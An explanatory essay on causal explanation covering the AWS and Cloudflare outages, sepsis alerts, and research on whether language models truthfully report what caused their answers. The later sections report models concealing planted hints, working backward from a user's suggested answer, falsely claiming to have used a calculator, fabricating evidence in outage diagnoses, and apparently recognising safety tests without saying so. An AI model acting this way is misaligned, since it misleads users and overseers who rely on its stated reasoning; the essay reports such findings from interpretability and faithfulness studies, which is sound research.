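Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names on the internet into numerical addresses. A program called the DNS Planner regularly produces a plan, which lists the machines that should answer to each DynamoDB name. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, work independently to put these plans into effect. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. On that night the steps were as follows:

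1. The first Enactor checked its plan, found it newer than the last one and began to apply it.
2. Unusual delays forced it to retry several names. Meanwhile, the Planner produced many newer plans.
3. A second Enactor quickly applied the newest plan to every name.
4. The second Enactor began its clean-up.
5. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and replaced the newest plan with its old one.
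6. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and the name no longer led to any address.

The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could update, so engineers had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure began.

Calling the old plan 10 and the newest plan 50 makes it easier to compare other orders.

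| Order of actions | Plan in use at the end |
|---|---|
| First Enactor checks 10; second applies 50; first applies 10; clean-up deletes 10 | None |
| First Enactor checks 10; first applies 10; second applies 50; clean-up deletes 10 | 50 |
| Second Enactor applies 50; first checks 10 and rejects it as too old; clean-up deletes 10 | 50 |

The first two rows contain the same four actions, but only the first ends in an outage. A list of the actions without their order would be true but invalid as an explanation, because the outage doesn't follow from it. In the third row, the check prevents the harm because it comes late enough. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the last one, but this was no longer true when it acted.

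AWS identifies the root cause as a latent *race condition*, a defect that does harm only when events occur in a certain order. The unusual delay was also a cause, since without it the first Enactor would have finished before the newer plans existed. AWS has good reason to emphasise the defect, because it can remove the defect but can't prevent every delay.

The hours that followed illustrate the second temporal condition. At 4 a.m. customers still could not start new virtual machines, although DynamoDB had been working since 2:25. The system that manages AWS's physical servers holds a lease on each one and renews it every few minutes, using a check that depends on DynamoDB. While DynamoDB was down, leases ran out, and a server without a lease can't accept new virtual machines. Once DynamoDB was back, so many servers needed leases that attempts to grant them timed out and had to be queued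 again. At 4:14 engineers began limiting incoming work and restarting parts of the system, and by 5:28 every server had a lease.

"DynamoDB is down" was therefore a false explanation of the failures at 4 a.m., while "DynamoDB went down and the leases ran out" was a good one. The difference matters to an engineer because working on DynamoDB could not have ended those failures.

The times AWS gives also place one effect before its cause. AWS attributes errors in its Redshift data service to the DynamoDB failure, but it dates the errors from 11:47 p.m. and the failure from 11:48. Rounding, or a monitoring tool that groups errors into intervals of a few minutes, could easily produce this gap. Because Redshift plainly depends on DynamoDB, it makes more sense to doubt the exact times than the causal explanation.

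### Cloudflare, November 2025

A month later, websites that use the network company Cloudflare began to show error pages. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) describes how the company's engineers first suspected a flood of hostile traffic and later found a fault in the company's own systems.

At 11:05 UTC they had changed the permissions on a database. A query to that database built a file of features for a machine-learning model that detects bots. The query did not specify which part of the database to search, so after the change it began to return duplicates. These pushed the file past 200 features, the most the traffic software had reserved memory for, and the software crashed when it read the file.

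Cloudflare's engineers had reasons to suspect an attack. The network kept failing and recovering, which is unusual for an internal fault. The company's status page also went down, although it runs entirely outside that network. A series of very large attacks had occurred recently.

| Observation | If it was an attack | If it was the file |
|---|---|---|
| The network failed and recovered repeatedly | Fits attacks that come in waves | Fits: a new file came every five minutes, good or bad depending on which part of the database ran the query |
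| The status page failed too | Fits an attacker with two targets | Unexplained |
| Large attacks had occurred recently | Fits | Irrelevant |
| Limits on traffic and accounts did not end the errors | Fits poorly | Fits |
| On the older traffic software, every visitor got a bot score of zero | Unexplained | Fits |
| An earlier version of the file restored service | Unexplained | Fits |

Early on, the engineers had mostly the first three observations, and an attack explained those better than the true cause did. The status page had failed by coincidence. A correct explanation of an outage doesn't have to explain everything that happened at the same time, but during the outage engineers can't yet tell which events are related.

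Cloudflare was also moving customers to a new version of its traffic software at the time. Both versions went wrong, though someone reasoning from order alone might have blamed the move. The old version showed no error pages, but it scored all traffic as zero, so websites that blocked suspected bots could turn away real visitors.

The engineers established the cause by intervening. At 14:24 they stopped the creation of new files, and a test with an earlier file succeeded. They then sent a good file to the whole network, and most services recovered by 14:30. The network had already recovered several times without help, so this recovery would have been weak evidence if the failure had still been intermittent. By then, though, every part of the database was producing bad files and the failure was constant. The engineers also restarted the traffic software, but the restart alone can't explain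 the recovery, because the software crashed whenever it read more than 200 features and would have crashed again with the bad file.

A reader could not derive the crash from the numbers Prince gives. He writes that the file doubled in size and that the model normally uses about 60 features, but twice 60 is 120, well below the limit of 200. The file may have contained more entries than the model used, or "doubled" may be imprecise, since he also writes that the duplicates more than doubled the rows. Given the crash and the recovery, this mismatch casts little doubt on the cause.

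### Sepsis alerts

The same problem of order affects systems that predict events. Many US hospitals use software that warns clinicians about patients at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One widely used product, the Epic sepsis model, calculates a score every 20 minutes from a patient's electronic record, which includes the clinicians' own actions. If a doctor suspects sepsis and requests a blood culture, a model can use that request to predict sepsis and then alert the doctor, who already suspected it.

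Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested how much of the Epic model's accuracy came from predictions made this late. They used records of 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between 2018 and 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They counted an order for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test as a sign that clinicians had recognised sepsis. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

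They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Predictions included | AUROC | Patients with sepsis whom the model flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
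| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of all patients had sepsis, picking patients at random would have worked about as well as the alerts in the last row. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the data the model relies on reflects clinicians' own suspicion of sepsis (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024).

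A doctor may suspect sepsis, order a blood culture and start treatment before the model issues an alert. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis only after the alert, "the model warned of sepsis before it began" can be true by those criteria and still misleading. The alert came before the event the model predicts but after the start of treatment, which is the event that matters to the patient. It cannot explain why the doctor acted, because she had already done so.

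The drop in accuracy has other possible causes. 2 Minute Medicine's *Artificial intelligence prediction model demonstrates limited potential for early sepsis detection* points out that less information is available early in a stay, which would make any model less accurate, and that the data come from a single hospital. The scoring method may also have contributed, because Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, whereas patients without sepsis typically stayed for days and so may have had more chances to reach a high score. That could help explain why the AUROC fell slightly below chance. Even so, the model would give poor early warning, since it flagged only one in five patients with sepsis before treatment.

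Epic replied that several organisations had studied the same model in practice, with different workflows, and had published findings of positive effects on patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*). This is compatible with the Michigan result, because a late alert could still help if, for instance, it prompted a colleague who had not seen the first doctor's order. But that benefit would not come from predicting sepsis before anyone suspected it.

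Part of the problem is the event that developers choose to predict. Many date the onset of sepsis in their models' training data using a formal definition called *Sepsis-3*. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they would have started 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. A model could therefore predict that onset several hours ahead, but still after these clinicians would have started treatment.

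Some newer models control the timing of their data more strictly. Belfer's 2026 summary for doctors describes models built on more than 2.3 million children's emergency visits. They use data from only the first four hours of care to predict sepsis within 48 hours, before any organ has begun to fail, and they reached an AUROC of at least 0.9. Their inputs include vital signs, age and a triage rating assigned by a nurse. Because of that rating, even these inputs may reflect some clinical suspicion, but at a stage when an alert could still change what the clinicians do.

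### Language models that diagnose outages

Companies have begun to use language models to find the cause of outages like those at AWS and Cloudflare. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) studied how well such models reason about these causes. They used recorded data from two test systems made of many small services, one with 152 faults and the other with 148. The true causes were known because the experimenters had introduced the faults on purpose. For the first system, they discarded any fault that overlapped with the previous one or followed it by less than 45 seconds, which made the order of events much clearer than in a real outage.

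Each model received a list of alerts and information about how the parts of the system were connected. It had to propose three possible causes, each with a location, a type of fault, a route by which the trouble spread and a written justification. The experiments covered six open-source models in up to three modes. In the single-pass mode, the model answered at once. In the step-by-step mode, known as ReAct, it alternated between reasoning and looking things up. In the planned mode, it wrote a plan and then carried it out. The 48,000 runs took 228 days of computing time.

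The best model's first answer gave the right location and fault type in only 31% of cases on the first system and 3.5% on the second. Random guessing would have been right in about 2% and 0.1% of cases.

To study the reasoning, the researchers defined 16 kinds of error and had another language model, GPT-5, look for them in 3,073 transcripts. The table shows the share of transcripts in which GPT-5 found each kind of error.

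| Error | Single pass | Step by step | Planned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little evidence for the claim | 85.3% | 85.1% | 69.8% |
| Spurious causal attribution: nothing supports the causal link | 83.9% | 72.5% | 60.2% |
| Fabricated evidence | 51.8% | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Blaming one copy of a service without evidence specific to it | 37.7% | 29.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreading a measurement | 31.1% | 27.5% | 30.2% |
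| Arbitrary choice of evidence | 27.9% | 36.2% | 34.3% |
| Temporal misordering: the cause comes after its effect | 26.3% | 22.6% | 15.8% |
| Contradicting itself | 14.6% | 15.4% | 27.9% |
| Blaming the component that reported the problem | 13.5% | 15.4% | 14.2% |
| Logical fallacy | 11.6% | 21.4% | 20.2% |
| Arithmetic error | 5.2% | 0.9% | 4.7% |
| Settling on one cause too early | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
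| Excessive speculation | 0.3% | 22.2% | 20.9% |
| Keeping a claim after evidence against it | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |
| Repeating itself without progress | 0.0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Treating an imagined lookup result as real | 0.0% | 7.1% | 5.6% |

*LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis*, the University of Waterloo's summary of the study, lists fabricated evidence as one of the two most common errors. By these counts, spurious causal attribution was more common than fabricated evidence in all three ways of working.

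In an example of temporal misordering from the instructions to GPT-5, a model attributes memory problems that began at 12:15 to a database save that started at 12:20. In an example of spurious attribution, a model attributes a slow service to heavy disk use by a machine that does not host that service. Inferring that one event caused another merely because it came first is a logical fallacy.

Riddell and colleagues recommend checking timestamps with a program, which could catch many temporal errors but would leave most causal errors in place. Even if every transcript with a temporal error also contained a spurious attribution, at least 44% of transcripts in each way of working would contain a spurious attribution and no temporal error. Listing the alerts chronologically instead of grouping them by component did not reliably improve the answers, because the better arrangement varied by model.

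A model could also name the right fault but describe an impossible route. In the single-pass version on the first system, the model with the best first answers named the right fault in 31% of cases, but its first answer gave a route that exists in the system in only 15%. So in at least 16% of cases, it named the right fault but described a route the trouble could not have taken. An engineer who followed that route would inspect the wrong parts of the system.

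These rates call for some caution. GPT-5 marked a transcript if an error occurred in any of the three proposed causes, and the models had to supply three even when they had evidence for only one. Two of the researchers checked only 30 of GPT-5's assessments, though their agreement was high. The researchers chose the models, which had 3 to 104 billion parameters, because companies could run them on their own machines. Much stronger models now exist, so the results are better evidence of which errors to look for than of how often current systems make them.

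### What must a system reveal?

Someone who wants to learn a cause needs enough information to tell the actual sequence of events from others that would have looked the same. Finkbeiner, Frenkel and Siber (2025), in *An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements*, state this as a requirement that a computer can check before anyone uses the system. They write it in *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "at the previous step" to ordinary logic. In slightly simplified notation, the requirement is

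□ (ψ → ∃X. Kₐ (X causes ψ))

Here ψ is the outcome, □ means "at every step" and Kₐ means "person *a* knows that". Whenever the outcome occurs, there must be some X that the person knows to be its cause. She knows something if it holds in every possible run of the system that matches what she has observed so far. In this version, X covers only her own actions, so she learns from it what she could have done differently.

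The paper's example is a Dutch auction, in which the price falls at each step and the first bidder wins. Bidder 2 bids at step two, and Bidders 1 and 3 bid at step three. Bidder 1 loses because she did not bid at either of the first two steps. A bid at step one would have won, and a bid at step two would have tied with Bidder 2 and might have won.

If Bidder 1 sees only her own bids and the auctioneer's actions, she can't learn this. As far as she can tell, Bidder 2 may have bid at step one, in which case a bid at step two would have been too late. Showing her everyone's bids would tell her, but it would expose the other bidders. Finkbeiner and colleagues instead add a signal at the step when the first bid arrives. Bidder 1 then learns when she would have had to bid, but not who beat her.

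Ana's lender would fail a requirement of this kind because it sends the same refusal whichever check stops a file. To meet the requirement, it would have to send a different letter for each check.

A prototype can check such requirements, along with privacy requirements, on systems with up to several thousand states. The system behind DynamoDB, with hundreds of thousands of DNS records, is far larger. The logic also assumes that all participants count the same steps and keep a record of everything they have observed. Machines with drifting clocks don't share such a count, so the requirement would need a different notion of time for them, perhaps one based on Lamport's order.

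## Do language models report what caused their answers?

Ana can't tell from her lender's standard letter what caused the lender to refuse her. A language model asked why it gave an answer will write a much longer, fluent explanation, but the reasons it gives may have had nothing to do with the answer.

A *chain of thought* is text that a model writes on its way to an answer. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) describes it as representing the intermediate steps towards a solution. Developers train *reasoning models* to write a long chain of thought before answering. A model can also write an account afterwards, when someone asks how it got its answer.

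A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. All the text so far, including the model's own, is input for the next token. A chain of thought written before the answer can therefore influence it. An explanation requested after the answer cannot influence it, but could still describe its cause correctly, as an official reason written after a decision can.

A language model's explanation of its answer doesn't have to describe the computation that produced the answer, which consists of many numerical operations for each token. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that a model learns to do a task and learns to explain it through different processes. It learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training data, which mostly describe how people do things.

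*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) illustrates the problem with a question about whether the product of the two smallest prime numbers is greater than their sum. The chain of thought gives the product as 6 and the sum as "2 + 3 = 23", then concludes that the answer is yes because 6 is greater than 5. The 5 appears nowhere in the earlier steps, and 6 is not greater than 23, so the right answer must have come from something other than the written steps. The paper raises the possibility that the model answers yes to any question about prime numbers.

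### The human precedent

Psychologists found something similar in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned position as a reason. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often lack direct access to the processes behind their judgments, and explain those judgments using general beliefs about how such judgments are made.

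*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reviews this research and its critics. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that an effect measured across a group can't show what any one person could or couldn't report. A particular shopper who took the pair on the right may really have preferred its feel. Johansson and colleagues later asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces, and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Many people didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The researchers had recorded each person's choice, so they could tell which accounts were wrong.

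### Planting a hint

Researchers can test a language model much as the shoppers were tested. They ask a question, note the answer, and ask again with a hint that points to a different answer. In one version, from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), the hint is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is a certain option, picked at random from those the model did not choose. If the model switches to that option, the researchers check whether its chain of thought mentions the professor. The *disclosure rate* is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint.

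Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 40 of 100 questions. If its reasoning mentions the hint in 10 of those cases, the disclosure rate is 25%. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so perhaps 4 of the 40 answers would have switched without a hint. Nobody can tell which 4, so Smith and Miller's objection applies here too. But the hint still explains most of the switches, so a 25% rate means the model usually left out a cause of its answer.

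The best-known early study, *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023), put worked examples before each question and reordered their options so that the right answer to every example was "(A)". This pattern made GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 more likely to answer "(A)", and the biases tested in the study cut accuracy by as much as 36% on a set of 13 tasks. The models' stated reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern, and instead gave reasons for the wrong answer based on the content of the question.

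Those models wrote a chain of thought only when prompted to. In 2025, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer left in the question's metadata. Even with long reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint that changed its answer only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

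Reported disclosure rates have risen since 2025. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested reasoning models from several families and found an overall disclosure rate of 69.7% when another language model judged the reasoning. A different automatic procedure, based partly on keywords, gave 82.6% for the same study. The two methods differed by 43 percentage points for hints that appeal to the user's opinion and by 33 points for hints that appeal to consistency. Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare, and the rise may be partly due to the choice of models, hints and judge.

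In every model family in the study, models were less likely to disclose hints that exert social pressure than hints that involve breaking a rule. Models also acknowledged hints more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. This second gap matters to users who see only the answer, but its size is uncertain because the study measured it by keyword matching.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted a thought, such as one about avoiding Lincoln, directly into the model's chain of thought, then measured how often the model followed it and how often the model disclosed it when explaining its answer. The Qwen models followed the inserted thought almost every time, whether it was plausible or extreme, while DeepSeek-R1 partly resisted the plausible ones. Disclosure was limited for most models and lowest for extreme thoughts. Qwen3-235B, the largest Qwen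 model in the study, disclosed extreme thoughts only 17.9% of the time. Here the written reasoning did help cause the answers, but the models' later explanations often left it out.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose someone asks a model which metal is best for a cable and adds the hint that a professor favours aluminium. The model writes that aluminium is light and cheap, then chooses it. The professor's opinion may have determined which facts the model wrote down, and those facts may have led to the answer. If so, the chain of thought correctly gives the facts as a cause but omits the professor's opinion, just as the explanation "your payslip was missing" omits the web form that lost the payslip.

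The objection is a good reason not to treat every omission as a false explanation, but the omitted cause is the one a reader would most want to know about. If the model would have praised copper had the professor favoured it, the facts about aluminium are poor evidence that aluminium is best. The paper also warns that searching for words can mislead in the other direction, because reasoning can mention a hint without being influenced by it.

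### Cutting and altering the reasoning

Researchers use hint tests to find out what a model's reasoning leaves out. To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, they change that reasoning. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the chain of thought short and made the model answer at once, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. Šekrst and Geld report that the answer often stayed the same, which suggests that it didn't depend on the written steps. The results varied widely from task to task, and on most tasks the larger, more capable models depended less on what they had written.

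Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are left if five break out of three boxes of twelve. It writes "3 × 12 = 36", then "36 − 5 = 31", and answers 31. A researcher changes the first line to "3 × 12 = 46", deletes the rest, and has the model continue from there. If the model now answers 41, its answer depends on the written figure. If it still answers 31, it may have settled on 31 before writing anything, or it may have corrected the error without saying so. The test can't distinguish these two cases, although only the first would mean that the original written reasoning didn't produce the answer.

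Deleting the reasoning can also fail to reveal a cause. Suppose the model copied 31 from the last line of its reasoning, but would have calculated 31 directly without the reasoning. Deleting the reasoning then makes no difference, although it produced the answer. The "but for" test had the same problem with the missing payslip, because there too a second route would have produced the same outcome. Changing the last line to "36 − 5 = 21" would help, because a model that copies the line would answer 21, while one that ignores it would still answer 31.

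*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured the probability a model gave to each option when it had to answer immediately, and then let the model write a chain of thought. The study focused mainly on Mistral-7B answering commonsense questions. When one option was already much more probable than the others, the reasoning was shorter, usually supported that option and gave fewer reasons to reject the others. When the probabilities were closer together, the answer depended more on the quality of the reasoning.

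| Model and task | Accuracy when answering at once | Accuracy after writing a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, common sense | 71.1% | 69.0% |
| Mistral-7B, mathematics | 21.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo2-7B, common sense | 62.3% | 76.6% |
| OLMo2-7B, mathematics | 24.4% | 52.8% |

The reasoning helped most in mathematics, where these models did badly without it. The evidence is largely correlational and comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters, which are small by current standards. It fits the idea that a chain of thought is more likely to contain the cause of an answer when the model had no strong answer before reasoning.

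### Texas and California

Changing a model's text tests the computation only indirectly. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku by training a second, more readable network to imitate parts of it. The second network breaks the model's internal activity into *features*, which here means patterns of activity that often correspond to recognisable concepts, such as Texas, rather than inputs, as in a loan model. The researchers then drew a graph of how the features influenced one another and the next word.

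Researchers gave a language model the beginning of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it continued with "Austin". The model could have memorised the connection between Dallas and Austin, or worked out that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin. The researchers' graph showed a path through features for Texas. Because the graph describes an imitation of the model, they tested it by changing the activity of the original model.

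| What the researchers changed | What the model then favoured |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Austin |
| Suppressed the features for Dallas | Capitals of other states |
| Suppressed the features for naming a capital | Words that are not capitals |
| Replaced the features for Texas with those for California | Sacramento |

The last row is the best evidence for the intermediate step. If the model had only memorised that Dallas goes with Austin, we would not expect replacing Texas with California to produce Sacramento. The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the explanation "it worked out the state and then the capital" is true but incomplete.

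Few answers can be traced this well. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published examples come from these successes. Even for those examples, the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does.

### How the model adds

The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. It answered 95. When they asked how, it described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carried the 1, and added the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

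The graph showed a different method, with two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other used the last digits and what was in effect a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95. No feature in the graph corresponded to carrying the 1.

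The model's account is valid, since its steps lead to 95, and its statements about numbers are all true. But it is mostly false as a description of what the model did. The part about 6 and 9 comes close, because the model did combine those digits. A reader would not discover the false description by checking the arithmetic.

The researchers checked the last-digit feature's label by testing the feature in a different setting. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which requires adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which fits the new feature because 9 + 9 = 18.

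Other models add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three mid-sized models that represent numbers as points on a helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix in a way that resembles turning the hands of a clock. For example, on a dial with ten positions, moving 9 places forward from 6 leads to 5, the last digit of 6 + 9. If they are right, it would also be wrong to explain these models' answers by the school method of adding digits and carrying the one.

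### Working backwards from the answer

In another experiment, a user asked a model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and claimed to have worked it out by hand and gotten 4. The model can't calculate that cosine directly. Its chain of thought gave the cosine as 0.8, then multiplied it by 5 to get 4.

The graph showed that the model had worked backward from the suggested answer of 4. Since the cosine was going to be multiplied by 5, the model inferred that it had to be 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers suggested other final answers, the model's reasoning consistently ended at those instead.

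This explanation is valid, because 5 times a cosine of 0.8 is 4. It is false, because the cosine is about 0.76 if the angle is in radians. It also reverses the causal order. The text presents the cosine as the reason for the 4, but the model wrote 0.8 because 4 had been suggested. One can likewise derive the flagpole's height from the shadow it causes. The multiplication may still be a real step in producing the answer, because the 0.8 may influence what the model writes next.

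The researchers compared this with two other cases. When nobody suggested an answer to the cosine problem, the model claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. When the problem contained the square root of 0.64 instead, the graph showed the model taking the square root of 64, as its reasoning implied. Suggesting a wrong answer to this problem led to some second-guessing but did not change the result. The same model can therefore write faithful and unfaithful reasoning about two very similar problems, depending on whether it can do the calculation.

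The graphs don't show why the model used the suggestion, because the method doesn't trace what determines which earlier words a model draws on. The researchers also knew what to look for. Reversed reasoning would be harder to find in ordinary use, where nobody has planted the answer.

### Turning activations into text

Experts need a lot of time to read such graphs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. It starts with an *activation*, a long list of numbers that records a model's internal state at one token. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, receives the activation and writes a description of it. Another copy, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*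 calls this a round trip from activation to text and back.

The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the score. If *h* is the original, *ĥ* the rebuilt version and *h̄* the average activation, the score is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

The score is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. If guessing the average leaves an error of 10 and the descriptions reduce it to 3, the score is 0.7. Autoencoders trained for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

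A description can score well without being readable, so training begins with summaries, written by another Claude model, of what a model might be processing as it reads a passage. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style. The resulting descriptions contain many false statements. In one case, they falsely stated that a passage about Korean history mentioned a particular source. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and check them by other means.

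In one check, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's real activation. The steering worked about half the time, and the second line most often ended in "mouse" or "house". This shows that the edited text can steer the model, though the edit contained the word that the model then wrote.

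Another experiment avoids that weakness. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and a user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then replaced "rewarded" with "penalized" in descriptions saying that even numbers were rewarded, and steered the model with the difference between the original and edited versions. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they steered it in a random direction. Since the edit didn't name any number, it must have affected something that came before the choice of number. However, the model's tendency to give even numbers depended on small details of the set-up, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

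The descriptions also led to hypotheses that other evidence could confirm. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Descriptions of its activations referred to Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers searched the training data for a cause and found questions translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

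In another case, a calculator tool was rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had calculated 491 before using the tool, and a graph like the one for Dallas supported this.

### Sufficient information or a true description?

Šekrst and Geld argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing. They imagine a description which says that an activation responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be all that the reconstructor needs to identify the activation. The second claim is about what the activation does, and a false one would score just as well if its wording led the reconstructor to the same activation. They compare this to a witness who can pick a suspect out of a line-up but doesn't know what the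 suspect did that night.

An experiment on the Alignment Forum website supports them. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes two autoencoders for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers started one with ordinary summaries and the other with summaries they had told Claude to make false. After training, they had another Claude model score how true the claims were of the text, allowing partial credit.

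| | Started from ordinary summaries | Started from false summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction score | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Claims true of the text | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The false descriptions were nearly as good as the ordinary ones for rebuilding the activation. They probably still carried some information, since they usually quoted the last word of the passage correctly, and the part of a description that covers the last word affects the score most. The wrong details may also have varied with the subject in ways that the reconstructor could learn. Training did remove useless text, since a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, which the researchers had added to every summary, soon disappeared from the descriptions.

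This was one small model with a small training set. The autoencoder for Opus 4.6 made more true claims despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61, which is further evidence that the score does not measure truth. Of its claims about a text's theme, 64% were true, compared with 28% of claims naming a person or thing and 24% of claims about details.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims usually harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but they call this a weak check on any single claim. They base their case on the interventions and other corroborating evidence. Šekrst and Geld accept the value of this evidence but point out that every deleted claim was about the text the model had read, not about what the model was doing with it.

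The disagreement matters most where nobody can check the answer independently. In safety tests, a model may behave well because it has recognised the test. Descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations suggested such recognition in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned it. The descriptions suggested recognition less often in ordinary use, and usually less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The rate also rose or fell as predicted when the researchers steered the model's activity towards or away from awareness of testing.

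Šekrst and Geld take this to show that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that the state is a belief about being tested. A state that responds to artificial-sounding prompts or the format of an exam would behave in the same ways. Their criticism is fair, but someone who only wants to know whether a test is realistic may not need to settle whether the state is a belief, since a model that responds to artificial prompts can behave differently in ordinary use in either case.

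### When models get it right

Most of these experiments were designed to find cases where models misreport what caused their answers. In others, the stated reason did affect the answer. Lindsey and colleagues described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, and had Claude 3.5 Haiku choose one more symptom to ask about. The model chose visual disturbances, explaining that the case suggested pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for pre-eclampsia had been active before the answer, although the word wasn't in the question. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model favoured asking about loss of appetite instead, which fits a disorder of the bile system.

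That explanation could still be a lucky guess, because any medical textbook would connect those symptoms in the same way. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues addressed this problem by training GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays according to randomly generated weights. For flats, the weights might set how much natural light mattered compared with quiet. The models could then report with some accuracy how much weight they gave each attribute, and further training made their reports more accurate, including reports about other decisions. General knowledge of what people want in a flat would not have revealed the random weights. The training examples contained choices but not the weights, so the models weren't repeating a description they had read.

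Models also have some access to their internal states. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite work in which Lindsey inserted a concept directly into a model's activity, and the model could sometimes report what the concept was. However, a user with a single report cannot tell whether it is accurate.

Written reasoning can also be defended without assuming that models have self-knowledge. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation between one token and the next. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the text is part of the computation. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this argument in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), which distinguishes reasoning that carries out a computation from reasoning that rationalises an answer. A model needs no written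 steps to adopt a professor's suggested answer, so it can easily do so without mentioning the suggestion.

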